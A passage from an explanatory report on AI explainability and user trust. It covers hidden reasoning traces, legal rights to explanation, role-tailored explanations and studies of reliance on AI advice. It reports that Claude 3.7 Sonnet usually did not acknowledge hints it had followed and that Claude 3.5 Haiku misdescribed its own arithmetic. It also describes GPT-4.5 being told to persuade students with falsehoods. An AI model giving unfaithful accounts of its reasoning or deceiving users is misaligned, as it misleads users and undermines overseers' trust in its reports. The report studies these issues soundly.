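Distillation is also a stronger reason to restrict bulk access than to refuse a patient who wants to see the reasoning behind one answer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain. But copiers often spread their requests over networks of fraudulent accounts, so a company may struggle to tell a copier's account from the patient's.

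Only one of these reasons, user experience, concerns how ordinary readers respond to a trace, so the spread of summaries is weak evidence that full traces confuse or alarm people. It also doesn't show that summaries serve users better. Showing that requires experiments like the one by Palod and colleagues.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

A company can also try to make the model honest about its reasoning. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave and is used in training. It says Claude should practically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with, including by creating a false impression through selective framing or technically true statements.

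Anthropic also wants Claude to be open about its confidence and reasoning. Claude may explore ideas freely before it answers, but the answer should follow from that reasoning, and the reasoning should reflect what really drives its behaviour. Claude can decline to share information as long as it doesn't mislead anyone.

Claude would violate these rules if it agreed with a doctor's diagnosis because she had suggested it, but hid her influence by listing only medical reasons, even if all those reasons were true. Such an answer would also fail Baier's test of trust.

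The constitution is good evidence of what Anthropic wants, but not of what Claude does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, usually did not acknowledge the planted hints it had followed. A model may also lack the self-knowledge that honesty requires, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added numbers suggests.

The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary of that reasoning, so it cannot correct mistakes in the summary. A user might therefore read a misleading account of honest reasoning.

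### Complaints about hidden traces

Some developers objected as soon as OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. As someone who builds software on language models, Willison wrote that he was "not at all happy about this policy decision". In June 2026 a programmer writing as 0o_MrPatrick_o0, in *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary*, described opening the session logs of Anthropic's coding tool to inspect the model's reasoning. The log held 600 encrypted characters and no readable text.

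Summaries can also fail to arrive. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complained that they requested summaries and received none. According to a reply that described OpenAI's internal position, this was known and expected under certain conditions, particularly when the model was using tools.

O'Shei makes the most practical objection, which is that developers pay for the reasoning and need it to find out what went wrong in long automated tasks. O'Shei concedes that the reasoning is not always reliable, but thinks it is often the first sign that an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) has stopped following instructions. If the reasoning is hidden, the agent may do more damage before someone stops it.

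A trace does not have to be complete for this use. Even if it omits half of what influenced the model, it could still contain a plan to delete the wrong files. A summary might include the plan too, but the developer has to trust the summarising model not to leave it out.

The developer Armin Ronacher, writing in August 2026, thinks there is probably a good reason to keep traces separate from what users normally see. He also thinks companies have made traces sound more exotic than they are, since they are only text that the model writes before its answer.

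All these critics and commentators write software and chose to publish their views. Their complaints document real problems they encounter in their work, but can't show how many users mind, or whether a patient asking a chatbot about a mole would open the trace if she could.

### Google's advice to designers

Companies discuss users' trust more directly in their advice to product designers. *Explainability + Trust*, a guide from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, recommends aiming for the right level of trust, not the highest. For example, it suggests that after 6 p.m., an app that recommends running routes should warn runners that its data does not cover street lighting, instead of only telling them to be careful. The specific warning lets runners judge which routes to avoid.

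The guide often recommends partial explanations. It says designers should explain what affects users' trust and decisions, but can leave out whatever is unknown, very complex or not useful. For an app that identifies plants, it suggests "This leaf is not a maple because it doesn't have 5 points". This justification is short and clear, but it is a faithful explanation only if the number of points affected the result. A designer who wrote such sentences from a botany book would be doing what Wick and Thompson proposed.

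Some of the advice would raise trust in a bad product as easily as in a good one. The guide recommends familiar design and, for a new feature, references to outside sources that users already trust. If the running app displayed the local council's list of routes, for example, runners might trust the app's own suggestions because the council's were good. Stating a product's limits early, as the guide also advises, can counteract this. So can model cards and system cards, in which developers describe a model's training and tests.

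### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the courts call CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them.

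The agency had only produced a score, and the refusal had come from the operator. But the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled on this kind of arrangement in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the ruling, a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

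Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weighting. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal baffling. A Viennese court asked an expert what she would need to know. The expert's list came close to full disclosure:

- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
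- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice did not adopt this list as the test. It held that CK could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

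The judges reasoned that the right is meant to help people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, as the GDPR allows. People can't do either properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision, and a formula that CK cannot follow does not give her that understanding. Even if the calculation is complicated, the company must find a simple way to explain the result.

The ruling also excludes justifications unrelated to the calculation. Suppose the agency had written that people with low incomes often fail to pay their bills. That might be a good reason to refuse someone a contract, but if CK's income had played no part in her score, it would not describe what the agency "actually applied". In the terms used for AI explanations, the Court requires a faithful and understandable account.

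An acceptable letter could be short. The Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might write: "We used your age, sex and address. With the same age and sex but an address in the next district, you would have passed."

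Even if CK had no intention of moving, she could use this invented letter to argue that her address is weak evidence of whether she can pay €10 a month, or to point out that the agency had the wrong address. But the sentence is a counterfactual explanation, and it has the weakness that Günther and colleagues identified. It might no longer hold by the time she had moved.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the judges ruled that EU law does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that invokes a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can therefore examine the details while the customer receives a short account.

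This arrangement partly answers an objection to the first draft of the EU's AI Act. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) argued that explanations were replacing disclosure. Whoever provides an explanation chooses what goes into it, and often no outsider checks whether it is true. Citizens may not understand raw documents, but journalists, lawyers and campaign groups can study them and make problems public. The paper cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority's algorithm disproportionately flagged families with a migration background, and officials reportedly justified decisions by saying that the algorithm had made them.

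The Court's procedure lets an outsider look at the method, but mainly when a company claims secrecy and someone pursues the case. A customer who receives a plausible letter may never suspect that it is wrong. CK had an unusually clear warning because the information she received contradicted the decision.

Her case also shows that people can wait years for an explanation they have a legal right to. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the agency provided nothing more. More than five years later, the Court of Justice was still settling what the agency owed her. The judgment establishes what companies must tell people, but it gives no evidence of how many companies comply or whether customers understand the letters.

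### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly concern those made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when an employee makes the final choice, provided the organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and a person it affects thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

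Most systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the Act's high-risk list. If an employee of the phone operator had reviewed CK's score before refusing her, Article 86 could require the operator to explain the score's role in the decision and what else the employee considered. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so it would add little if the score alone had determined the refusal.

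CK could not yet rely on it with confidence. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, came into force that July. The National Law Review reported that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems that assess credit fall under the earlier date. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules for classifying them. It is therefore safer to assume that the right applies from 2 December 2027.

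Neither law gives people a general right to read a chatbot's reasoning trace. Article 86 would not help the user of a skin-lesion app either, because she consults it herself and no organisation makes a decision about her.

A lender that used a hosted language model to assess applicants would have to explain its decisions, but the model's developer might give it only a summary of the model's reasoning, or nothing. The lender could rerun an application with one detail changed at a time, repeat each test enough times to rule out chance, and tell the applicant which changes affected the decision.

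## Surveys and role studies on what different people need to be told

In CK's case, the Court of Justice wanted the customer to get a short explanation, while an authority or a court could see the details. Many designers follow the same principle and aim for role-appropriate explanations. Usually the role is that of the person asking, so a patient and an engineer learn different things about the same output. It can also be the system's own role. A surgeon who delays a patient's breakfast can explain the risks of anaesthesia, while a nurse may just say that patients must fast before surgery and that she can't change the rule.

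### Four people around one system

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, classify people by what they know and what they want to do. Developers know the technology but not the field in which people use it, and for operators, such as doctors, it is the other way round. Validators, such as auditors, know something of both. The people a system makes decisions about, such as patients, usually know little of either. For a skin-lesion system, their needs might look like this:

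| Person | What they must decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to change the model | Which features of a photograph cause mistakes, such as a pink tint |
| Doctor | Whether to remove the mole for testing | What the system detected, and how reliable it is for patients like this one |
| Patient | Whether to see a doctor or take another photograph | What the result means, and when it could be wrong |
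| Auditor | Whether the system is safe and fair enough to use | Error rates for different skin types and cameras, and where the training data came from |

Some products and standards already distinguish between audiences. *Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) mentions an IBM demonstration with separate screens for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the engineering standard IEEE P7001, which lists five groups, including bystanders and accident investigators, and sets levels of transparency for each. For end users, the levels run from no information to explanations that continuously adapt to the user.

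Most such classifications rest on their designers' judgment. Hoffman and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals and found that many were speculative and that few researchers had asked the people concerned.

### What lay people asked for

For *EUCA* (2021), Jin, Fan and colleagues interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area in 2019, none of whom had technical knowledge of AI. Participants imagined using AI to price their house, predict their risk of diabetes, decide whether to buy a self-driving car or study birds for an exam. They first said what they would want to know, then chose among cards showing twelve kinds of information, such as the most important factors, similar cases, decision rules and the system's accuracy.

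To decide whether to trust the system, most participants wanted to know how accurate it was. Jin and colleagues think lay people use accuracy as a substitute for assessing the system's reasoning, which they usually cannot do. One participant said that nobody without medical training could judge an explanation of a diabetes prediction: "I just know the accuracy and that'll be fine." Others would go by the company's reputation, approval from a health authority or the amount of training data. These resemble Moore's trust proxies, because they let people depend on someone else's assessment.

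Some participants wanted more than an overall accuracy figure. One wanted to know how far to trust the car on rainy days, and a woman wanted to know whether the diabetes research had studied enough women. Only a test drive would convince some participants. Many also asked for the reasons behind a prediction, especially when it contradicted their own view. Some saw no point in reading an explanation when the prediction matched what they expected.

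However, the reasons could mislead participants, who tended to treat the factors that mattered most to a prediction as causes they could act on. One participant saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in the diabetes prediction and decided to focus on diet instead of going to the gym, although the chart did not show that dieting would work better.

In the diabetes task, Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they would pass on to their family and to their doctor. The answers varied widely but did not differ significantly between the two audiences. This is weak evidence against tailoring, because the participants were guessing what a doctor would want and the study included no doctors. The cards also showed invented content for imaginary decisions. The interviews recorded what people think they would want, which may not be what helps them. Nearly all the students Haubitz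 and colleagues surveyed wanted to know how an algorithm worked, but explaining a simple one made students less likely to follow its good advice.

### People with more than one role

Hoffman and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, and all but two had experience of more than one role. For example, a developer might also train users, and a user might write some software. Winikoff and colleagues point out that the interviewees also took up different viewpoints at different times, including those of roles they did not hold. Hoffman, Klein and colleagues call the concept of a "stakeholder" misleading for this reason in an earlier version of the study, *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems* (2021).

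Only about half of the 18 professionals said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. They wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Some had to explain the system to others, so they needed to know more than would satisfy their own curiosity. They also needed access to engineers and vendors they trusted, which a written explanation cannot provide. All 18 had postgraduate degrees and 16 were men, so their answers are weak evidence of what patients want.

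A job title is therefore a poor basis for choosing an explanation. A dermatologist who finds a dark spot on her own arm is a patient as well as a doctor, and when her clinic is deciding whether to buy the system, she needs much of what an auditor needs. *Beyond expertise and roles* (2021) drops such labels and describes people's knowledge separately from their needs. It counts personal knowledge as well as formal training, so it would include what a patient has learned from living with melanoma for ten years. A designer could also let users choose the question they want answered.

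### Reasons for having the system at all

Someone rejected by an institution may want to know why anyone should decide cases this way, which neither accuracy figures nor a list of factors can answer. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that explanations for these people should include the goals and values behind a system. By "justification" they mean the reasons for using the system, not the case-by-case arguments that some philosophers want a second model to write.

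They expect such justifications to meet a need that technical explanations ignore, help people decide whether to accept or contest a decision, and make institutions think about accountability from the start. A justification should state values, present several points of view, invite challenge and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader.

Kolářová and Schmude's two example information sheets concern a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Job counsellors would have used the ratings when deciding what support to offer, but the plan stopped in 2020. One sheet covers whether a wrong rating could harm people, with arguments on both sides. The other lists the ethical principles that guided the system's development, as stated by the institution. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system meets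 those principles in practice, without which a jobseeker would learn only what the institution says about itself.

Kolářová and Schmude report no test of the sheets on jobseekers. Their best evidence that values matter comes from an earlier project by Lee and colleagues, in which people affected by a food donation system chose which values it should prioritise. They became more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere. But these people had helped design the system, so a sheet that jobseekers only read might not have the same effect.

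The two also warn that an institution can tune a justification to please its readers while its system discriminates. They therefore want justifications to come with factual explanations, and they give public institutions the main responsibility for checking systems. When people have to protect their own rights without simple tools, they often stop trying, as with cookie banners.

They think technical explanations and performance statistics may suit medical imaging, where there is a correct answer. But a skin-lesion app also involves a value judgment. A lower threshold for flagging moles would catch more cancers but also send more healthy people to a doctor. Someone chose the threshold, and a patient could reasonably ask why they chose it.

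### Accounts that fit the system's role

A user may also need to know what job the system is supposed to do. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) describes a robot that patrolled a public boardwalk near Los Angeles and advised people not to litter. When a fight broke out, a bystander tried to call the police by pressing the robot's buttons, but they did not call anyone, and the robot kept patrolling.

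The robot could have explained that its job was to prevent littering and that only an authorised city official could redirect it. This would have told the bystander to look for help elsewhere, which a description of the robot's motors and sensors would not. Arnold and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explanation that people may want from a robot:

- A causal explanation describes what led to the action.
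- A purposive explanation gives the goal the robot was pursuing.
- A justificatory explanation gives the rule or social norm it was following.

Arnold and colleagues insist that all three must accurately describe how the system works. If the robot says it stayed off the sand because of a rule, the rule must have affected its route. A rule that an engineer adds to the explanation afterwards to reassure people would not count. This standard is stricter than the philosophical view that good reasons need not be causes. It is harder to meet with a trained network, which may contain no explicit goal or rule to report, so they propose robots that reason with explicit norms.

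### Robots that refuse requests

Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, built a program of this kind. It draws on Confucian role ethics, in which people's duties come from their relationships with others. Each rule combines a situation, a relationship and an action. In ordinary words, one of them is:

student is taking an exam AND robot is the student's teacher → giving the answer is forbidden

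When someone asks for a forbidden action, the program finds the rule against it and turns that rule into a refusal. The refusal can give no reason, or it can cite the situation ("you are taking an exam"), the role ("a good teacher should not give their student answers"), or both.

The researchers filmed a robot giving each kind of refusal in four scenes. Each of 120 online participants watched four videos, which together covered all four scenes and all four kinds of refusal. After each video, participants rated the robot's intelligence, their trust in it and their confidence that they understood how it made decisions. The table shows the differences supported by at least moderate evidence.

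| Robot's role and the request | Trust in its reliability and capability | Confidence in understanding | Perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate: tell its supervisor to take out the trash | Role and combined beat situation and no reason | Role beat situation and no reason; combined beat no reason | Combined beat situation |
| Teacher: give a student an exam answer | Situation and combined beat role and no reason | Situation and combined beat no reason | Combined beat role and no reason; situation beat no reason |
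| Teammate: fetch a toolbox that a colleague is using | Any reason beat none | Any reason beat none | Any reason beat none |
| Friend: hide a meeting from a friend | No difference | Any reason beat none | No difference |

Mentioning the role therefore helped in some scenes but not in others. In the office, the situation alone ("I'm in the workplace") did not explain why the robot couldn't pass on a request, but mentioning the role did, because viewers learned that the other person was the robot's supervisor. In the exam room, the exam was the convincing reason, and a robot that mentioned only its role as a teacher may have seemed unhelpful.

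Wen and colleagues suggest that the teacher's explanation also failed because it implies that the robot could have given the answer if it had not been the student's teacher, although helping someone cheat would still be wrong. Yet if the rule above were the program's only rule about exams, the implication would be true of the program, and the explanation would show that the rule was too narrow. The explanation would also mislead by leaving out the exam. A student might expect the robot to refuse help with practice questions too, which the rule does not forbid.

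The experiment measured only how confident viewers felt, not whether they could predict what the robot would do next. Every request in the videos broke a rule, so the study also did not test whether role-based reasons would make people trust a robot that wrongly refused. The viewers did not know the relationships beforehand. In a real office, people would already know who the supervisor was, so hearing it from the robot might add little.

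### One body of evidence, several accounts

Language models have made it easy to write a separate explanation for every reader. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, a system that does this for predictions of diabetes and stroke. It starts from a fixed record of each case, which contains the patient's data, the prediction and the SHAP value of each factor. The researchers call this record an ExplanationCard. It is a file for software, unlike the cards for readers that Günther and colleagues proposed.

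Three language-model agents then write an account for a clinician, a patient or a data scientist:

1. The Framer decides on the order, tone and level of detail.
2. The Narrator writes the text.
3. The Reviewer compares the text with the record and can send it back up to twice.

In one case, the Narrator listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction. Both factors had counted against that prediction, so the Reviewer sent the text back.

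The finished accounts still differed in how well they matched the record. The table shows two measures, both based on claims that another language model extracted from each text.

| Reader | Direction of each factor's effect matches | Order of factors matches |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 100% | 99% |
| Data scientist | 100% | 99% |
| Patient | 70% | 79% |

When simply told to write for a patient, a language model preserved the direction 99% of the time, so XstrAI's extra steps did not make its patient accounts more faithful on this measure. Some of the mismatches may come from vague wording rather than errors.

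In accounts for patients, XstrAI deliberately moves up factors that they can change, such as body mass index, and moves down those that they can't, such as age. Musicco and colleagues regard this as a legitimate adaptation. But if a patient reads the order as a ranking, she may think her weight affected the prediction more than her age, while her doctor reads the opposite. The lay people Jin and colleagues interviewed used such rankings to decide what to change in their lives.

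Musicco and colleagues do not include the model's accuracy, which was 68% for diabetes and 77% for stroke, in their list of contents for the record. Yet most people interviewed for *EUCA* wanted to know a system's accuracy before trusting it.

Only 15 people tested XstrAI: five clinicians, five data scientists and five lay volunteers standing in for patients. Each person rated six explanations written for their group on a scale from 1 to 5. The lay volunteers gave 4.2 for understanding the factors behind the prediction, but only 3.0, the neutral point, for whether the explanation increased their trust. Clinicians gave 4.7 for understanding and 4.1 for trust. Nobody rated a competing version or answered questions testing their understanding. In a larger comparison, three language models ranked XstrAI's explanations first for clinicians and patients and third for data scientists. The models'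 rankings often differed from one another on the explanations for clinicians, and such rankings can't show whether patients would understand the text.

### When the accounts conflict

The main objection to separate accounts is that they can hide conflicts. For example, a skin-lesion app might tell a patient with dark skin that it found no sign of melanoma in her mole, and tell her doctor that the score was just below the threshold. A report for auditors might state that the app misses more melanomas on dark skin. All three statements could be true, but the patient has the most to lose from not seeing the other two. If reading them would make her stop relying on the result, the account she was given fails Baier's test of trust.

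Accounts written for different audiences can also contradict each other. A company could assure patients that lighting makes no difference while its engineers try to fix photographs that lighting has turned pink. Neither group would notice unless someone compared the texts.

One remedy is to base every explanation on a single record that an outsider can check. Winikoff and colleagues favour explanations that come directly from the part of the system that makes the decisions, or from a log of what it did and considered, like an aircraft's flight recorder. If a separate model produces the explanations, developers can change the stated reasons in test cases and check that the system's behaviour changes too.

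*Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025) describes a care-home robot that logs which conditions in its control program triggered each new action. Software predicts from the wording of a question whether a resident, a relative or a technician is asking, and a language model rewrites the logged causes for that person. The prediction was right 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the role.

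Thirty people, mostly staff of a university electronics department, compared explanations of a robot's actions on behalf of residents, relatives and technicians. They generally preferred the version that used the robot's log, the person's role and the question together. But rewriting the log could change the facts. The log recorded that the robot had offered a resident called Alberto the menu because he "had not ordered any food". The version for his family read that he "had not eaten yet", which might worry them, and all 30 participants preferred it. The most popular version for technicians began "I selected the menu for Alberto", which wrongly suggests that the robot chose his meal.

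Accounts that match a shared record can all be wrong if the record is wrong. XstrAI's record relies on SHAP values, which Günther and colleagues showed can be a poor guide to what would happen if a factor changed. The robot's log comes closer to describing how the system works internally, because the robot's control program consists of explicit conditions. A neural network that classifies moles has no such conditions to log, but its developer could record the photograph, software version, score and threshold, so that an auditor could check whether the patient and the doctor had received the same result.

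Even with a complete record, a developer could leave the error rate for dark skin out of the patient's account. Letting every reader open the other accounts would make such omissions easier to discover, though perhaps few patients would look. Neither the XstrAI study nor the robot study tested whether people who read different accounts of the same case end up with compatible beliefs. Researchers could test this by giving a doctor and a patient their separate accounts, then asking both how likely the system is to be wrong and what would have changed its result.

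## Design studies of accounts based on training and track record

A biographical account helps users judge how far to trust an AI system by stating how developers trained and tested it, how well it has performed since, and which cases it can't judge reliably. Similarly, a doctor who has examined thousands of moles may be unable to explain exactly why one of them worries her, but she can tell the patient how far to trust her opinion. She might say that she trained in a skin-cancer clinic, that laboratories have checked her diagnoses for twenty years, and that she would like a colleague to look at this mole because she has treated few people with dark skin.

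"Biographical account" is not a standard term, and researchers mostly study the parts of such an account separately. But the idea comes naturally to users. One of Jin and colleagues' interviewees called a training database "the experience that AI has", and trusted a system more if its database was larger. A biographical account can support extrinsic trust, which rests on a system's behaviour rather than its reasoning. Outsiders can also check the account by inspecting the data and repeating the tests, without understanding the network.

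### Why training is easier to describe than weights

A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network consists of millions of numerical weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that engineers can inspect every weight but cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

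They explain this by compressibility, meaning whether a short description can replace a long one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for the board game Go, although people have written many books of advice. Recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from one another. For example, no general principle would let anyone work out that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Engineers can shrink image-recognition networks, but not easily below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people can't make sense of the smaller networks either.

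If this is right, any readable description of a trained network will leave out most of what makes it work. But a description of the training method can be short and complete, because the network's design, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the weights fit on a few pages.

But that description would not help a patient much, because similar code could train a network to recognise melanomas or birds, depending on the data. Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody can communicate the data either, because a person who was given every image and label would still not grasp them as a whole. They were advising neuroscientists to study how brains learn, and they value the training recipe mainly because it helps people build and change networks.

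A biographical account therefore has to summarise the data, and a summary can leave out important information. Users could have learned about the coloured patches that misled the classifier in Nauta and colleagues' study from one line in a table of the training data, but only if someone had thought to count the patches.

### Describing the data to users

*Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) presents the design of a screen that shows users information about a system's training data. Anik and Bunt started from datasheets, in which the creators of a dataset document it for engineers, and arranged the information as questions and answers. The screen covers how the data was collected, whose data it is, what the dataset is suitable for and what problems it has. After interviewing 17 people, they dropped the questions about who had created, funded and maintained the dataset, because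 participants did not find the answers useful.

In the main study, 27 people read about four imaginary systems. Two, which recommended bail decisions and recognised facial expressions, had training data with obvious problems, such as small samples and too few people from some groups. The other two, which assessed university applicants and identified speakers by voice, had fairly balanced data. The table shows participants' median ratings.

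| Rating | Scale | Balanced data | Data with obvious problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6–42 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4–28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1–7 | 5 | 4 |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they might be due to the choice of systems. The bail and facial-expression systems were always the ones with problems in their training data, and people may distrust software that helps decide who stays in jail regardless of the data it was trained on. Anik and Bunt did not show anyone the bail system with balanced data, or without an explanation.

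The interviews are better evidence that the descriptions mattered. Twenty-two participants said that the content of the explanations had affected their trust. One of them appreciated being told that facial recognition had a 3.7% margin of error but found that figure unacceptable. The other five participants trusted the systems more just because someone had provided an explanation. That trust fails Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust, because the developer of a bad system can also provide an explanation.

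Four of the nine participants with training in machine learning thought the explanations would suit experts better than lay people. None of the others shared this concern, but the study did not test whether they had understood the explanations. It also did not use working systems, so it cannot show whether participants trusted the systems that would have performed best.

### Model cards and knowledge limits

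Developers already write biographical accounts for other professionals. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card covers a whole product, including its safeguards. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish one with most major language models.

In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) consider model cards useful but warn that requiring a disclosure does not make it informative or easy to understand. Developers can describe only the weaknesses they know about, so they also depend on data suppliers to document their data honestly.

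A model card is the same for every case, so it may warn that a model does badly on blurred photographs, but users have to notice for themselves that a photograph is blurred. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this job to the system. Under its "knowledge limits" principle, a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

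Their example is a program that identifies birds. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the program should reply that it cannot find a bird. If the user submits a blurry picture of a bird, it should reply that it has found a bird but cannot identify the species. A skin-lesion app could similarly reject a photograph of a coffee stain, and ask for a sharper picture when a photograph of a mole is blurry.

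A network can be very confident and still wrong about a photograph that looks ordinary but shows something the developers never tested, such as a rare form of melanoma. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, used a system that tries to detect such cases by showing a reliability score next to its melanoma score. The reliability score is based on how consistently the network's layers match a new image with similar training images. One picture scored 98 out of 100 for melanoma but only 11 for reliability, so a user should treat the melanoma result with caution.

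Phillips and colleagues note that describing a system's limits can reveal how it works, especially to someone who combines many descriptions. A developer may therefore have commercial or security reasons to keep these descriptions vague.

### One system in two clinics

Even an accurate test result can mislead people if they don't know how common the disease is. Suppose a skin-lesion system catches 90% of melanomas and correctly clears 90% of harmless lesions. A specialist clinic and a general practice each use it on 2,000 patients, who have one lesion each. The clinic has 100 patients with melanoma, because other doctors send suspicious cases there, while the general practice has 20.

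| | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged | 90 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Harmless lesions flagged | 190 of 1,900 | 198 of 1,980 |
| All lesions flagged | 280 | 216 |
| Share of flagged lesions that are melanomas | 90/280 = 32% | 18/216 = 8% |
| Melanomas among cleared lesions | 10 of 1,720 | 2 of 1,784 |

If *p* is the proportion of patients who have melanoma, the general formula is:

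share of flagged lesions that are melanomas = 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

The statement "This system is 90% accurate" would be true at both the specialist clinic and the general practice, but a patient whose mole the system flagged might think she had a 90% chance of cancer. The specialist clinic should tell her that about one in three lesions flagged there is a melanoma, and the general practice should tell her that about one in twelve is. For patients whose lesions are not flagged, the chance of a missed melanoma is about 1 in 170 at the specialist clinic and 1 in 890 at the general practice.

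A consumer app would need another statement. If 10 of its 10,000 users had melanoma, it would correctly flag 9 of them and wrongly flag 999 other users, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct. The developer may not know how many users have melanoma, and without at least a rough estimate it can't tell users what a warning means.

These calculations assume that the system works equally well in every setting. But melanomas in general practice may be at an earlier stage and harder to recognise, and people take photographs at home with worse light and different cameras. The classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues audited did badly on unfamiliar photographs, so each setting needs its own test and its own calculations.

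### Whether users act on a stated record

People do not always use an AI system's track record when they know it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that a system had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the system's answers. If the system performed as usual, they would have done much better by always accepting its answers. Adding explanations did not improve their accuracy. The study was small, and its statistics suggest about 27 participants.

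Ventura and colleagues tested a statement of the skin-lesion system's limits on 418 people in the UK, who each assessed 15 of its predictions. Everyone learned the system's overall accuracy beforehand. One group saw no example predictions, while others saw two confident ones, two unconfident ones or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result.

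On a scale from 0 to 100, people who received this warning trusted the predictions about 6 points more than people who saw no examples, and rated the predictions' accuracy about 6 points higher. But the warning may not have caused the difference, because people who saw one example of each kind without the warning gave ratings that did not differ reliably from those of people who received it. A general questionnaire about trust in the system also showed no reliable effect after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, such as their general tendency to trust AI.

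The researchers then measured how far each person's ratings were from the system's actual performance on the cases that person saw. Each participant had seen one of five sets of cases. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, and the introductory information for only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that users' experience with a system matters more than what they learn in advance.

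Some of that contrast comes purely from the arithmetic, however. Even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70, the gap between ratings and actual performance would have varied between the sets, because the system did better on some than on others. In the trust ratings themselves, the sets accounted for about 6% of the variation and the introductory information for about 5%.

The study also did not find that people's trust matched performance better as they worked through the 15 cases. They never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from.

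*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such feedback matters. In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, the language model GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

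Students accepted the adviser's fifth answer 95% of the time when its first four had been right, 80% when half had been right, and 61% when all four had been wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance. The record influenced the students, but the adviser was still persuasive after four mistakes in a row. An ordinary chatbot might have less influence, because the fifth question was one the students had felt particularly unsure about, and the researchers had instructed the model to persuade them, with falsehoods if necessary.

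When participants received no feedback, a good record gave the adviser no advantage. They accepted the always-wrong adviser's answers 48% of the time and the always-right adviser's 38% of the time. Patients who use an app to check a mole are in a similar position, because those whose moles it clears may never have a laboratory test. They can benefit from the app's record only if someone who knows the outcomes compiles it.

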